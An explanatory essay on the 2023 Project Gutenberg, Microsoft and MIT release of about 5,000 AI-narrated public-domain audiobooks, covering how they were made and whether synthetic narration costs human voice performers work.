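# AI narration of public-domain books, voice actors' work, and the 2023 Hollywood dispute over performers' likenesses

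## The free audiobooks of 2023 and how they were made

AI narration uses software instead of a person to read a book aloud. Public-domain books are the easiest to narrate this way because their copyright has ended or never existed, so anyone may copy, perform or record them. In 2023 Project Gutenberg, a volunteer-run library of free e-books, worked with Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to release about 5,000 of these books as audiobooks in a synthetic voice. Hollywood actors were on strike at the time, partly over artificial intelligence, and people soon asked whether audiobook narrators had the same reason to worry.

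SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors, broadcasters and many voice performers, went on strike at one minute past midnight on 14 July 2023 against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services. The strike ended on 9 November, after 118 days by the union's count (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). In a letter to members that day, SAG-AFTRA called the dispute the "TV/Theatrical/Streaming strike". It covered work for the screen, including what studios might do with digital copies of performers. Audiobook narrators work under other agreements, or under no union agreement, and could keep recording throughout.

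The audiobooks came out before September 2023, the date they are usually given. Microsoft's *Project Gutenberg brings free audiobooks to the global community* (2023) is dated 18 July, four days into the actors' strike, and puts their number at nearly 5,000. When Project Gutenberg announced the collection on the social network Mastodon, one reply began "Interesting timing given the SAG-AFTRA strike." The technical paper followed on 7 September, according to the business news site Quartz, and press coverage came with it. Quartz's opening lines, reprinted by the research blog beSpacific, described the technology as the kind of AI that the striking actors feared. The overlap was probably a coincidence, since the partners must have started a project of this size well before the union walked out.

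### Who normally reads a book aloud

In the United States, another year's books enter the public domain every 1 January. Project Gutenberg (2026) welcomed the books of 1930 this year, so the books of 1927 entered in 2023. Nobody owns the text of *Pride and Prejudice*, but whoever records it owns the recording, and a new translation of an old book has its own copyright. The person who remarked on the timing also recommended a human alternative to the synthetic *Iliad*, the actor Dominic Keating's reading of Caroline Alexander's translation. That translation is recent and still under copyright, so Project Gutenberg could not have used it.

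A publisher or author who wants a commercial audiobook usually hires a narrator, often after an audition. The narrator reads the book in advance, settles the pronunciations and the characters' voices, records the text, and then re-records whatever a proof-listener marks as wrong. Two forms of payment are common. One is a fixed sum per finished hour, meaning each hour of the completed audiobook. For example, if the rate is $200 and the book runs to seven hours, the narrator earns $1,400, which is $70 per hour worked if the job took twenty hours. The other is royalty share, in which the narrator takes little or nothing in advance and receives part of the income from sales, so a book that nobody buys pays little or nothing. Some contracts combine a reduced fee with a smaller share.

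Neither arrangement suits a free audiobook, because there are no sales to share and a donor has to pay the fee. Free recordings of old books have therefore come mostly from volunteers, above all at LibriVox, which the writer Hugh McGuire founded in 2005. Volunteers choose a public-domain book, record a chapter or the whole of it at home, and release the audio for anyone to use. A single novel may have a different reader for each chapter. LibriVox aims to make all public-domain books available as free audio, according to its *Bulgarian Homepage Translation*, a wiki page with the homepage text for translators. Project Gutenberg noted in its newsletter that LibriVox's catalogue had passed 20,000 audiobooks by late 2024. The recordings are also used to train synthetic speech. The dataset behind *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025), for example, pairs them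 with Project Gutenberg's texts.

Text-to-speech, software that turns written text into spoken audio, is the third way to get a book read. Older systems produced the flat voice of telephone menus. Neural systems learn from recordings. In training, the software repeatedly produces speech for a piece of text, a formula called a loss function scores the error, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce that score. Mark Hamilton, the MIT doctoral student who helped lead the project, told Popular Science (*AI narrators will read classic literature to you for free*) that the core resembles that of a chatbot's language model but produces sound instead of text. Given a short sample of a person speaking, the same network can also produce a voice clone, a synthetic voice that sounds like that person.

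### From web page to script

The paper is by Walsh, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Automatic Audiobook Creation*, and it is short, because its purpose was to accompany a demonstration at Interspeech, a speech-research conference. Most of the method concerns a problem that has little to do with voices. An e-book contains a good deal that nobody wants to hear: contents pages, page numbers in the middle of sentences, footnotes, tables, captions, notes by the volunteer who typed it up. A human narrator skips these without thinking. Software needs instructions, and Project Gutenberg's volunteers have formatted their books in many different ways over the decades. Walsh and colleagues call this variety the most significant challenge they met. Hamilton told MIT CSAIL's *AI generates thousands of free audiobooks* that deciding what listeners would want to hear became "more of an art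 than a science". (CSAIL is MIT's computer science and AI laboratory.)

They began with the HTML version of each book, the same markup that web pages use. HTML labels the parts of a document: one marker opens a paragraph, another a main heading, a third a smaller heading. A browser treats those labels as a branching tree, with the whole document at the root. Walsh and colleagues turned each book's tree into a list of numbers, partly with features they designed by hand and partly with a statistic called TF-IDF, which measures how characteristic an item is of one document within a collection. In its standard form the weight of item *t* in document *d* is

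weight(*t*, *d*) = tf(*t*, *d*) × log(*N* / df(*t*))

where tf(*t*, *d*) is how often the item occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents, and df(*t*) is the number of documents that contain it. Search engines apply this to words. Here the items were pieces of HTML. Take an invented case with 70,000 books. The paragraph marker occurs in all of them, so its logarithm is log(1), which is zero, and it does nothing to tell books apart. A label for page numbers that occurs in only 700 books gets a factor of log(100), about 4.6, and two books that both use it heavily end up looking alike.

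The team then grouped books with similar numbers, a procedure known as clustering, and drew the result as a map on which books with the same formatting appear close together. Several large clusters emerged. For the largest, the team wrote rules that converted every file into one standard layout, from which a program could extract the running text. A rule might delete anything with the page-number label and keep anything with the paragraph marker. Rules always produce the same script from the same file, and the team could run them quickly over thousands of books. However, they don't cover books that volunteers formatted in unusual ways.

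That drawback determined which books became audiobooks. Greg Newby, then director of the Project Gutenberg Literary Archive Foundation, described the selection in *Project Gutenberg expands access to literature by creating audiobooks with AI*, a 2024 episode of the Microsoft podcast Pivotal. The partners started with about 70,000 items and removed everything not in English, most children's and picture books, and items such as the text of the human genome. They then used clustering to narrow the rest to around 5,000 books of similar structure. They therefore chose books by language, type and tidiness of formatting. The procedure that Walsh and colleagues describe did not consider whether a human recording already existed, and the collection includes *Pride and Prejudice*, *Frankenstein* and *The Call of the Wild*, which people have recorded many times.

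Newby's account differs from the paper on one point. He told the podcast that the speech model had trained itself on the Gutenberg books, learning how dialogue and chapters work. Walsh and colleagues describe no such training. They say they used statistical analysis of the books to sort files, and produced the speech with neural text-to-speech that Microsoft and others had already developed. The paper is more reliable on this point, since its lead authors built the system.

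### Thirty-five thousand hours

In the last step, the team converted the text to speech. They used SynapseML, a software library that spreads machine-learning work across many computers, to send millions of sentences to the speech service at once. One machine could work on chapter one while another worked on chapter two, and a final job joined the pieces into an audio file. According to MIT CSAIL, the whole run took a little more than two hours on hundreds of machines. Microsoft estimates thirty seconds per book and Newby a "few minutes", a difference that may depend on how one counts machines running in parallel.

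The project produced over 5,000 audiobooks and about 35,000 hours of speech, an average of seven hours per book. MIT CSAIL says human narration can require "hundreds of hours of reading time per book", which cannot be right for books of that length. Walsh and colleagues more carefully refer to hundreds of hours to create, edit and publish an audiobook. Newby put the time for a person to read one book at fifteen to twenty hours. At that rate, one reader would need 75,000 to 100,000 hours to read 5,000 books, or roughly forty to fifty years of full-time work.

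The costs are harder to compare. Newby told Pivotal that processing cost "on the order of dollars for the whole collection", against thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars otherwise. Running hundreds of machines for two hours would cost more than a few dollars at commercial rates, and his figure is probably so low because Microsoft donated much of the technology. His figure for the alternative also looks low. At the illustrative rate of $200 per finished hour, narrators' fees for 35,000 hours would come to $7 million. Whatever the exact sums, Project Gutenberg could not have paid professionals to narrate a collection of this size.

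### One voice released, many demonstrated

The partners released finished recordings, most of them in what Walsh and colleagues describe as a clear and neutral voice. The researchers chose it because they think non-fiction needs nothing more, though they concede that fiction with dialogue gains from some acting. They do not say whose recorded speech the voice came from.

The emotional readings were part of the demonstration. To produce one, the software first separated narration from dialogue and identified which character spoke each line. A second model predicted the emotion of the line. The speech system then gave the narrator and each character a separate voice, with a tone that matched the emotion. None of these steps is simple. Novelists often leave out "she said", for example, and a mistake at the first stage gives a line to the wrong character.

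Visitors to the demonstration could also have a book read in their own voice. They picked one of the 5,000 titles, spoke a few sentences, listened to a preview, added a dedication if they liked, and received a link to the finished audiobook by email. The software used "zero-shot" text-to-speech, which can imitate a voice that was not in its training data from a short sample; MIT CSAIL puts the sample at five seconds. Newby liked the idea of a child hearing Beatrix Potter at bedtime in the voice of a parent who was still at work. The Decoder's *Microsoft and Project Gutenberg release over 5,000 free audiobooks* noted that it was unclear whether the service would be available outside the conference.

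Public accounts of the plays conflict. Microsoft wrote in July 2023 that some of the recordings, including Shakespeare's plays, had different voices for different characters. Newby said in 2024 that the partners had demonstrated this for Shakespeare but kept it out of the public collection because "it wasn't working quite well enough". Two listeners' reports support Newby's account. Techdirt's reviewer looked for the extra voices Microsoft had described and heard none, which made the plays "rather dull" (*New Project Uses AI To Turn Project Gutenberg Texts Into Free Audiobooks*). Brad Hill, who browsed the catalogue at length for an audio trade site, heard a single narrator throughout (*Project Gutenburg, MIT, and Microsoft collaborate on free audiobook project*). Researchers have kept working on the problem. *Audiobook-CC* (2025) presents a system that separates narration from dialogue and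 casts a voice for each part.

### Why Project Gutenberg wanted them

Microsoft made the offer, and Newby accepted at once. Project Gutenberg exists to give books away, and audio reaches people whom text does not, including those with visual impairments, children learning to read, and people who live far from a library. It had few audiobooks of its own. Newby told Microsoft that plenty of people wanted audiobooks but that Project Gutenberg had not proved very good at producing them, and that high-quality recordings were beyond what a team of volunteers could manage. In TIME's *Project Gutenberg Open Audiobook Collection*, he said that the organisation "isn't great at either creating or distributing" them.

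Between about 2002 and 2004, Newby and Michael Hart, who founded Project Gutenberg in 1971, had already put several hundred audiobooks read by the computer voices of the day on the site, along with some read by people. Newby later told MIT CSAIL that "the quality just wasn't very good so we abandoned the effort". He seems to have meant the computer voices, because he said on the podcast that the machine readings disappointed him, while the human readers could express emotion, do different voices and understand what they were reading.

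Project Gutenberg's *The Audio Books Project*, an old page on the site, supports the second version. It announced that the library had stopped adding computer-generated readings but was still adding human ones with the help of LibriVox and another volunteer group, LiteralSystems. Most of the computer readings of Jack London's works had gone missing, and the one of *A Christmas Carol* contained the licence but not the story. So Project Gutenberg had no problem with the quality of human readings, but it could not find enough readers, or organise their work, for a library that was growing into the tens of thousands.

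### What a listener hears

The voice is male and youthful, with an American accent. The Quartz reporter found it fairly natural and thought it would be hard to recognise as synthetic, apart from an occasional stilted pause. Newby had reason to praise it, but said that a listener can still tell it is not human. By his account, it speeds up in exciting passages, changes a little for dialogue and pauses properly at the end of a chapter, all of which the voices of 2004 got wrong. It also stumbles over punctuation and proper nouns, and its pacing is sometimes off.

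Hayete Gallot, the Microsoft executive who hosts the podcast, played three readings of the opening sentence of *The Call of the Wild*, one by a machine from 2004, one by a person from 2023 and one by the new system. She could not understand the first and thought the third sounded more human than the second. This is weak evidence, because she is one listener judging a single sentence and her company made the voice, but the improvement from the first clip to the third is clear.

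Over longer stretches, listeners complain less about how the voice sounds than about how hard the text is to follow. One person who replied to the announcement on Mastodon had sampled a couple of books and found the timing often so unlike an actor's that they kept having to stop and reconstruct a sentence in their head. They thought they could probably get used to it over a whole book. The Techdirt reviewer, who was friendly to the project, reported that the voice struggled with the poems of Gerard Manley Hopkins and the harder parts of Shakespeare. A human reader has to decide which words in such lines belong together before speaking them, and a neutral delivery gives listeners little help in working that out for themselves.

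Other faults come from the script, and a better voice would not fix them. Where the rules missed a page number or a stray note, the software read it out. Hamilton told Popular Science that such leftovers produce "strange artifacts" and that better judgement about what to skip was the main goal for later versions. On the collection's web page, Project Gutenberg and its partners warn of errors and strange pronunciations and provide a link for reporting them. A narrator's proof-listener would have caught most of these before publication, but volunteers could not have checked thirty-five thousand hours by ear, so in practice the public did the checking.

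TIME still named the collection one of the best inventions of 2023, and Project Gutenberg began work on a larger one. Project Gutenberg (2025) announced in its December newsletter that a second version would cover all 70,000 of its books. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would select the text to read aloud, replacing the hand-written rules that had kept most of the library out. Each book would probably come in both a male and a female voice. Newby died on 21 October 2025, before the new version was released, according to Project Gutenberg's *About Greg Newby*. His successor's first newsletter, in January 2026, still listed the new audiobooks as "coming soon".

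## The case that no performer loses by it

Narrators arguably lost nothing to the Gutenberg collection. Anyone may record a public-domain book, so no rights holder was about to hire a reader. Most of these books had no recording, because nobody expected one to earn back the narrator's fee. Where a free recording existed, it had usually been made by volunteers, who had no wage to lose. On this view, the alternative to having software read *The Ramrodders*, a little-remembered novel by Holman Day, was no recording at all, and people who cannot read print gain a book.

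The project's makers supplied parts of this argument. Walsh and colleagues describe both professional narration and volunteer projects such as LibriVox as slow and expensive, so neither can easily keep up with the number of books. Newby told Microsoft that the software saved "days of volunteer labor" on each book, which means the people he saw it helping were unpaid. Volunteers would not have recorded the whole library soon. LibriVox reported 1,116 completed projects in the first ten months of 2023, and at that pace 5,000 more books would take nearly four years.

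Companies that sell audiobooks make a similar case for books in general. Bob Carrigan, chief executive of Amazon's Audible, told Publishers Weekly (2025) that only two to five per cent of books exist in audio, and said AI could help offer "every book in every language". When Apple launched AI narration in January 2023, it said that publishers convert only a fraction of books, "leaving millions of titles unheard", according to MacRumors' *AI-Narrated Audiobooks Now Available in Apple Books* (2023). But Carrigan and Apple were offering a service to authors and publishers, who could hire a narrator but may choose the software because it is cheaper. Apple does not accept public-domain titles. The argument is stronger for Project Gutenberg, which had no money or plans to hire narrators.

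The ordinary market for narrators also offers little work on public-domain books. ACX is Audible's marketplace, where authors and publishers post books and narrators audition for them. According to ACX's *How audiobook rights work*, public-domain books "do not typically make good candidates for audiobooks", and nobody may post one there as a project. The distributor behind Voices by INaudio accepts a performer's own recording of a public-domain book but generally doesn't help with production or casting, according to its *Public Domain Content Policy*.

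### Readers who gain

Walsh and colleagues expect new language learners to benefit, as well as the blind listeners and children whom Project Gutenberg had in mind. Newby said more broadly that "access to knowledge is a public good and a human right."

Blind people used synthetic speech long before audiobook companies took an interest in it. Weber, in *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks*, dates the first automated text-to-speech system to a Japanese laboratory in 1968. She dates IBM's first general-use screen reader, software that speaks the text on a display, to 1986. Weber, who teaches English at the Australian National University, surveyed more than 500 Australian audiobook listeners and found that about 17 per cent had knowingly heard an AI-narrated book. The rate was higher among listeners with vision impairments and other disabilities. She thinks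 the debate should centre on these listeners, because audio is essential for many of them and people will only ever narrate a fraction of published books.

Advocates for blind readers also stress choice. In November 2025 the National Federation of the Blind (2025), a US organisation, announced a partnership with the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs that gives federation members free premium access to a reading app. Its president, Mark Riccobono, said the app gives blind readers "real options in how they experience content". The federation was promoting a partner's product, but it also represents people who have relied on text-to-speech for decades.

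How much the Gutenberg recordings help these readers depends on what they already have. Project Gutenberg's e-books are free text, so anyone with a screen reader could already listen to *The Ramrodders*, and the ElevenLabs app will read whatever a user uploads. For such a reader, the recordings offer only a better voice or more convenience. They do more for a child, or for someone who can use a podcast app but not assistive software. If listeners can have any free text read aloud at home, withholding the recordings would not have produced many commissions for narrators.

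Blind listeners are customers for human narration too. A contributor to AppleVis, a community site for blind users of Apple products, says that they often use both text-to-speech and professional narration, depending on whether they are studying a textbook or enjoying a novel, and that a narrator's interpretation matters to them.

The accessibility argument alone cannot show that no performer loses, because it applies equally to books whose narrators are paid. Canada's National Network for Equitable Library Service chose *The Princess Bride*, a novel still under copyright, for its first AI-narrated audiobook (infoDOCKET, 2023). In 2009 the US Authors Guild blocked the text-to-speech function on Amazon's Kindle 2 e-reader, claiming that it infringed authors' audiobook rights, and many well-known writers objected on behalf of disabled readers. Nobody holds audio rights to a public-domain book,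 so only performers could lose. Whether they do lose depends on what would have happened without the software.

### The wage bill on paper

No single union rate exists, because SAG-AFTRA bargains with each audiobook company on its own. It has over 90 such contracts, and the rates differ from one to the next. ACX's *SAG-AFTRA Health & Retirement Contributions* sets a usable floor: a flat-fee job qualifies for union benefits only if it pays at least $250 per finished hour, with the contributions included. SAG-AFTRA (2013) described $150 to $240 as the industry standard a decade earlier. At $250, the collection's 35,000 hours come to

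35,000 × $250 = $8.75 million

About 12.3 per cent of this, or a little over $1 million, would go to the narrators' health and retirement funds. The podcast feed of the Project Gutenberg collection holds slightly less audio, 4,840 recordings and about 31,900 hours, which would lower the bill to just under $8 million.

That is what it would have cost to hire people for the whole collection. It overstates displacement, meaning paid work that a person would have had if the machine had not done it. A rough formula for the fees lost is

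loss = *H* × *r* × *p* × *q*

where *H* is the number of finished hours, *r* is the rate, *p* is the share of those hours that someone would otherwise have paid a narrator to record, and *q* is the share of those commissions that the free synthetic version prevents. People who say that nobody loses are claiming that *p* is zero, or close to it. The table assumes that *q* is 1, so that every commission disappears, and that the affected books are of average length.

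| Share of titles someone would have commissioned | Books | Finished hours | Fees lost at $250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 per cent | 100 | 700 | $175,000 |
| 10 per cent | 500 | 3,500 | $875,000 |

By Newby's estimate of reading time, the 500 books in the last row would occupy one narrator for about four or five years. The loss would occur once, be spread across the whole profession, and halve if half the commissions went ahead anyway. But the planned second version of the collection would cover 70,000 books. At the same average length and rate, narrators' wages would total $122.5 million, and 2 per cent of that is $2.45 million.

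### Austen and Homer are different

The true value of *p* varies widely from book to book. One page of the collection's feed on the podcast directory Podm8 lists twenty titles, including *The Odyssey* and *The Jungle Book*, but also Horatio Alger's *Sam's Chance*, the first volume of the correspondence of Wagner and Liszt, and part one of the third volume of *Beacon Lights of History*. A publisher would probably not pay someone to narrate the last of these. Obscure books clearly outnumber famous ones in this small sample.

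Publishers pay for recordings of famous old books, and the absence of a copyright helps. *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter the Public Domain* (Buccafusco and Heald, 2012) tested the claim that books fall into neglect once their copyright ends. It compared 171 public-domain bestselling novels from 1913 to 1922 with 174 from the following decade that were still under copyright, using searches of Audible, Barnes & Noble and LibriVox (Copyright Evidence, *Buccafusco and Heald (2012)*). An audiobook existed for 33 per cent of the public-domain novels and 16 per cent of the copyrighted ones, according to the legal-scholarship blog Written Description (2012), though some of that 33 per cent had only a free LibriVox recording.

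All twenty of the public-domain novels that people still read widely had been recorded, an average of 6.25 times each. Heald's other studies have consistently found public-domain works more available than similar copyrighted ones, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2019). No rights holder will commission a reading of an old novel, but any publisher may do so without paying a royalty for the text. For forgotten books, which never sold as these bestsellers did, *p* is probably very small. For an enduring classic it is close to 1, and several publishers may each hire a narrator.

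Homer had a large paying audience in 2026. Spotify reported that listens to the audiobook of *The Odyssey* rose by roughly 680 per cent after Christopher Nolan's film, according to The Lagos Review's *Christopher Nolan's 'The Odyssey' drives surge in Homer book sales*. Blackstone Publishing's *The Odyssey*, an eleven-hour reading by the actor Anthony Heald, carried advertising for the film. The Project Gutenberg collection includes an old prose translation that runs ten hours and twenty-one minutes. A narrator would earn about $2,600 for a recording of that length at the union minimum rate.

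The free recording was one of several synthetic competitors. Audible's *The Odyssey*, another prose translation, has computer-generated narration, costs $3.99 and also mentions Nolan's film in its description. Smithsonian magazine reported on an AI edition narrated in a clone of Michael Caine's voice. But according to The Lagos Review, the edition of Homer that readers most wanted was Emily Wilson's 2017 translation, which Project Gutenberg cannot offer, just as it cannot offer Caroline Alexander's *Iliad*.

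*Pride and Prejudice* suggests that a free AI narration need not stop a company from hiring actors for a new recording. The Gutenberg collection had included the novel for about two years when Audible (2025) announced a new adaptation in six languages, each with its own local cast. Audible's version stars Marisa Abela and Harris Dickinson, with Glenn Close and Bill Nighy in supporting roles, and sells for $14.79. But it is a dramatisation with famous actors, and a publisher deciding whether to pay a little-known narrator for a plain reading might choose differently.

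Some narrators publish public-domain audiobooks themselves. Karen Commins, an audiobook narrator, describes the process in NarratorsRoadmap's *Planning Your Trip to Public Domain World*. The narrator finds a book, checks that its copyright has expired, chooses a distributor, prepares a script, arranges editing and cover art, records the text and publishes the result. The narrator pays the costs and keeps all the royalties. Commins notes that narrators commonly find their texts on Project Gutenberg's site, which also supplied the texts for the software.

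Because nobody commissioned these narrators, the table leaves out income they could lose. A seven-hour book at $250 per finished hour would pay $1,750. A narrator who publishes the book herself and earns a hypothetical $3 per copy must sell about 580 copies to match that, and more to pay her editor. A free version on Spotify and Apple Podcasts could cost her some of those sales. She also has good reason to choose a book that nobody has recorded, so the effect can reach obscure titles, where the no-loss argument otherwise looks safest. The sums are small because few people buy such recordings.

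### Free readings by people came first

Paid narrators of old books were already competing with free recordings. By October 2023 LibriVox had 18,663 completed projects, the work of 13,313 readers, so the synthetic collection enlarged the stock of free audiobooks by roughly a quarter. LibriVox had been releasing free recordings for eighteen years, and they do not appear to have destroyed the market for paid readings of *Dracula*, since OverDrive, which supplies libraries, still lists one by the professional narrator Tavia Gilbert.

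Prices also support this reply. Buccafusco and Heald found that professional recordings of public-domain and copyrighted bestsellers cost about the same on average, although only the public-domain ones faced free competition from LibriVox. Among the twenty enduring novels on each list, the public-domain recordings were 24 per cent cheaper, at about $2.28 per hour of audio on CD, compared with $3.00 for the copyrighted ones. They attribute that gap mainly to the absence of royalties and to competition between editions.

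But those prices date from about 2012, when the free alternative was an amateur reading. In the study's experiment, people recruited online rated five-minute clips from one to six. Professional readings of public-domain novels averaged 4.30 and amateur readings, including LibriVox's, about 3.5, so anyone who paid was buying a noticeably better performance. Walsh and colleagues present their recordings as an improvement in this respect, "high-quality" and consistent where LibriVox varies with the volunteer and the room. The closer synthetic voices come to professional ones, the less LibriVox's history can reassure people who narrate the classics for money.

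## The case that performers do lose by it

Even if no publisher would have paid for a reading of *Beacon Lights of History*, AI narration could still harm narrators. The case for harm concerns the whole trade, including what publishers expect to pay, where new narrators find their first jobs and which books the software reads next. Performers' organisations in several countries have made parts of this case.

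### What the organisations have said

Equity, the UK performers' union, launched a campaign called Stop AI Stealing the Show in 2022. In its survey, 65 per cent of performers and 93 per cent of audio artists thought AI threatened their chances of work. The survey measured worry, and members who were already worried were probably more likely to answer. The Australian Association of Voice Actors told a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that about 5,000 voice actors' jobs were at risk. That figure is a forecast, and it includes advertising and radio as well as books.

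Anna-Sophia Lumpe chairs the German voice actors' association, the Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen. In *Sprechen erzeugt ein Glücksgefühl*, she writes that big technology companies are offering to solve a "problem" with human speakers that does not exist, and that they judge the craft by their own measures, which often don't fit it. In *KI*, a podcast she presents with the station voice of the broadcaster ZDF, Lumpe and Eck say that AI can only supplement people, not replace them. This view is consistent with a fear of job losses only if publishers will accept a worse reading because it costs less, and the case for harm largely depends on their doing so.

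In March 2023 SAG-AFTRA said that companies must negotiate with the union before digitally simulating a performer. Ana Maria Allessi, president of Hachette Audio, told a London Book Fair panel that the union's representatives had been open to discussing voice cloning and wanted to know the circumstances and terms, according to Publishers Weekly. Allessi speaks as an employer, but her account fits the union's public position. Such terms protect a narrator whose voice a company clones but do little for one who loses a job to a synthetic voice modelled on somebody else.

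In May 2025, Audible announced that selected publishers could use its AI voices. Stephen Briggs, who has narrated many of Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels, told the Guardian that this was a "dangerous path", and the novelist Joanne Harris called the scheme short-sighted.

### Four ways to lose work

The simplest way performers could lose work is direct substitution on the same title. Someone who would have bought a professional *Frankenstein* finds the free synthetic one first, or a publisher planning a new recording drops it because a free version is already on Spotify. If this happens often, publishers should commission fewer new readings of famous books in the Gutenberg collection than of equally famous books outside it, with no such difference for obscure titles. A researcher could check this because the project selected books largely by their formatting, which has little to do with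 popularity. Of two similarly famous novels, one may have been included and the other left out because of how volunteers marked up the page numbers.

Commercial synthetic readings compete with narrators in the same way. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Name Is Michael Caine* (2026) covers an *Odyssey* read in the actor's cloned voice. The recording lasts thirteen hours and is available in ElevenLabs' ElevenReader app (Petryszyn, *AI sklonowało głos Michaela Caine'a. Wszystko na potrzeby audiobooka Homera*, 2026). Caine is 93 and left acting in 2023, so the clone probably took no work from him. It competed with narrators like Anthony Heald, whose reading of Homer was on sale from Blackstone at the same time.

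Price pressure is different, because it can lower a narrator's pay on a book that no machine ever reads. Suppose that a human reading of a book lasting *H* hours brings the publisher extra income *G*, compared with a synthetic reading, and that the software costs *s* per finished hour. Hiring a narrator at rate *r* pays only if

*r* < *s* + *G* / *H*

In an invented example, a book runs seven hours, software costs $20 per finished hour, and the publisher earns $5 on each copy. If the human reading would sell 400 more copies than the synthetic one, *G* is $2,000 and the limit is about $306 per finished hour, so a narrator who charges $250 per finished hour gets the job. If the synthetic voice improves and the difference shrinks to 200 copies, the limit falls to about $163, and the narrator must accept a lower fee or lose the work. Fees could therefore fall before the number of jobs does. Free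 and very cheap recordings add to the pressure on fees if they lead listeners to expect low prices, since that also reduces *G*.

Some in the trade expect the market to split instead. The New Publishing Standard, a strongly pro-AI publishing site, reports one observer's comparison of human narration to a limited hardcover and AI narration to a trade paperback. The site's writer rejects the comparison because a hardcover and a paperback contain the same text, while two performances of a book differ. If listeners agree, narrators of prominent books could keep their rates while narrators of less prominent books lose theirs.

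Beginners are the most exposed, because new narrators often start with royalty-share jobs for self-published authors, who have little money and are the most obvious customers for a synthetic voice. If those jobs disappeared, fewer newcomers would earn anything, and later there would be a shortage of experienced narrators to replace those who retire. Established narrators might notice nothing for years. Helena Gustafsson, chief executive of the Swedish audiobook service Storytel, told the London Book Fair panel that listeners choose a human narrator when they can, but that clones of very popular narrators attract a lot of listening. A famous narrator may therefore earn money from a clone, but nobody would pay to copy a beginner's voice. Beginners could still practise unpaid at LibriVox, which accepts anyone.

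The last fear is that AI narration will spread from public-domain books to publishers' older copyrighted titles (the backlist), and then to new books, which provide much of narrators' income. If that is right, the companies' releases should follow roughly that order.

### Why an old book is the easy place to start

A company that wants to try AI narration has good reasons to start with public-domain books. It doesn't have to buy audio rights, no living author can object to the voice, and a famous title attracts listeners with little advertising.

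A rights holder can set conditions on the narration of a copyrighted book, but nobody could have done so for the Gutenberg recordings of Jane Austen, whose novels are in the public domain. The Australian producer Bolinda is working with the estate of the romance novelist Barbara Cartland, who died in 2000, and plans to clone her voice. The clone will speak only at the beginning and end of each audiobook, and human narrators will read the novels, according to Weber. Only a handful of Cartland's 723 novels had been available in audio before the agreement, so the voice clone came with new work for narrators. Some of her fans still called the idea "creepy".

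Authors and publishers used their power to refuse in 2009. That February, Amazon launched the Kindle 2 with an experimental text-to-speech function, and the Authors Guild objected that authors sell audio rights separately from the right to publish the text. Paul Aiken, the Guild's executive director, argued that a spoken version was a derivative work under copyright law, so Amazon needed permission. Roy Blount Jr., its president, argued in the New York Times that the Kindle's voices were already quite easy to listen to. The Guild was defending authors' income from audiobooks, and narrators had no formal part in the dispute.

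Amazon partly gave way within the month, letting rights holders decide title by title whether the function would work. It maintained that the function was legal, because the device made no copy and gave no performance, and predicted that text-to-speech would help professionally narrated audiobooks by introducing new customers to listening. Weber writes that the Guild "blocked" the function, which is true only of the books whose publishers switched it off, as Random House did. Organisations of blind and print-disabled readers protested outside the Guild's New York offices that April.

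*Who cares about artificial intelligence?* (2026), a University of Vienna study of human and synthetic audiobook voices, found only modest differences in listeners' ratings and concluded that AI voices now work as "a viable substitute". The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow had dismissed the Guild's worries in the Guardian, calling "nonsensical" any suggestion that a computer could become a serious competitor to a human reader. If artificial intelligence did one day produce perfect readings, he added, "we'll have bigger fish to fry than audiobook rights". He was right about the Kindle 2, whose voice few people would have chosen over an actor's, but his prediction now looks wrong.

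The Guild's concern about improving machine voices was therefore reasonable, but its remedy did nothing directly for performers. Authors could have the voice switched off but narrators could not, and nobody had the right to switch it off for a public-domain book.

### The order in which it spread

The companies started with publishers' e-books, not the classics. Google was offering publishers automatic narration by 2022, and Apple followed in January 2023, six months before the Gutenberg release. That week, Tischer (2023), in *Tod der Hörbuchsprecher?*, warned German readers not to dismiss Apple's computer voice by asking who would want to hear it, because the market was large and people were already used to such voices. The table gives the main steps. Weber is the source for most of the Audible and Spotify dates, The New Publishing Standard for Audible's invitation to publishers, and the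 distributor Bookwire for its own partnership.

| Date | Company | What it did | Which books |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | Google | Offered automatic narration on Google Play Books | Books that publishers submitted |
| January 2023 | Apple | Began selling AI-narrated audiobooks | Copyrighted books only |
| July 2023 | Project Gutenberg and Microsoft | Released the free collection | Public-domain books |
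| Late 2023 | Audible | Began carrying AI-voiced audiobooks | Mainly self-published books |
| Late 2024 | Audible | Let selected narrators earn money from clones of their own voices | Books those narrators take on |
| 2025 | Spotify | Accepted audiobooks made with ElevenLabs voices | Mainly self-published books |
| May 2025 | Audible | Invited selected publishers to use its AI voices | Publishers' lists |
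| March 2026 | Bookwire | Formed a partnership with ElevenLabs | Publishers' lists |
| 2026 | Spotify | Announced a tool for making AI audiobooks on its own platform | Self-published books |

AI narration eventually reached publishers' lists, but self-published authors, many of whose books were new, used it first. Google and Apple didn't need to rely on the public domain to avoid rights disputes, because they narrated only books whose authors or publishers asked for it. Starting with self-published authors was bad for beginning narrators, because those authors were the people most likely to have hired them.

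The backlist may also hold less unrecorded work than both sides assume. Allessi said that the large publishers had reviewed their older titles and had already recorded most of them or licensed them to audio companies. If so, many narrators have already been paid for that work, and AI narration could replace little there except new recordings of the same books. Rijo (2026) estimates in *Explaining AI narration* that about one in forty books has an audio edition. Both claims can be true if most unrecorded books come from small publishers and self-published authors.

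ACX, Audible's marketplace for authors and narrators, still prohibited AI narration in early 2026, and Audible accepted synthetic readings only when they were made with its own tools, according to The New Publishing Standard. A publisher that wants to sell on Audible, which the site says has roughly 63 per cent of the US market, must therefore hire a person or join Audible's programme. Narrators benefit from these rules, but they didn't negotiate them, and Amazon, Audible's owner, can drop them at any time.

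### Argon and the half-hour classic

The German audiobook publisher Argon comes close to the pattern that narrators fear, because it used old books to try out AI. On 10 November 2026 it began *longstoryshort*, a series that uses AI to cut literary classics to about thirty minutes. The first three titles were Heinrich Mann's *Professor Unrat*, Marie von Ebner-Eschenbach's *Die Totenwacht* and Arthur Schnitzler's *Die Frau des Weisen*. Argon could shorten all three without permission because German copyright lasts for seventy years after the author's death, and Mann, the last of the three to die, died in 1950.

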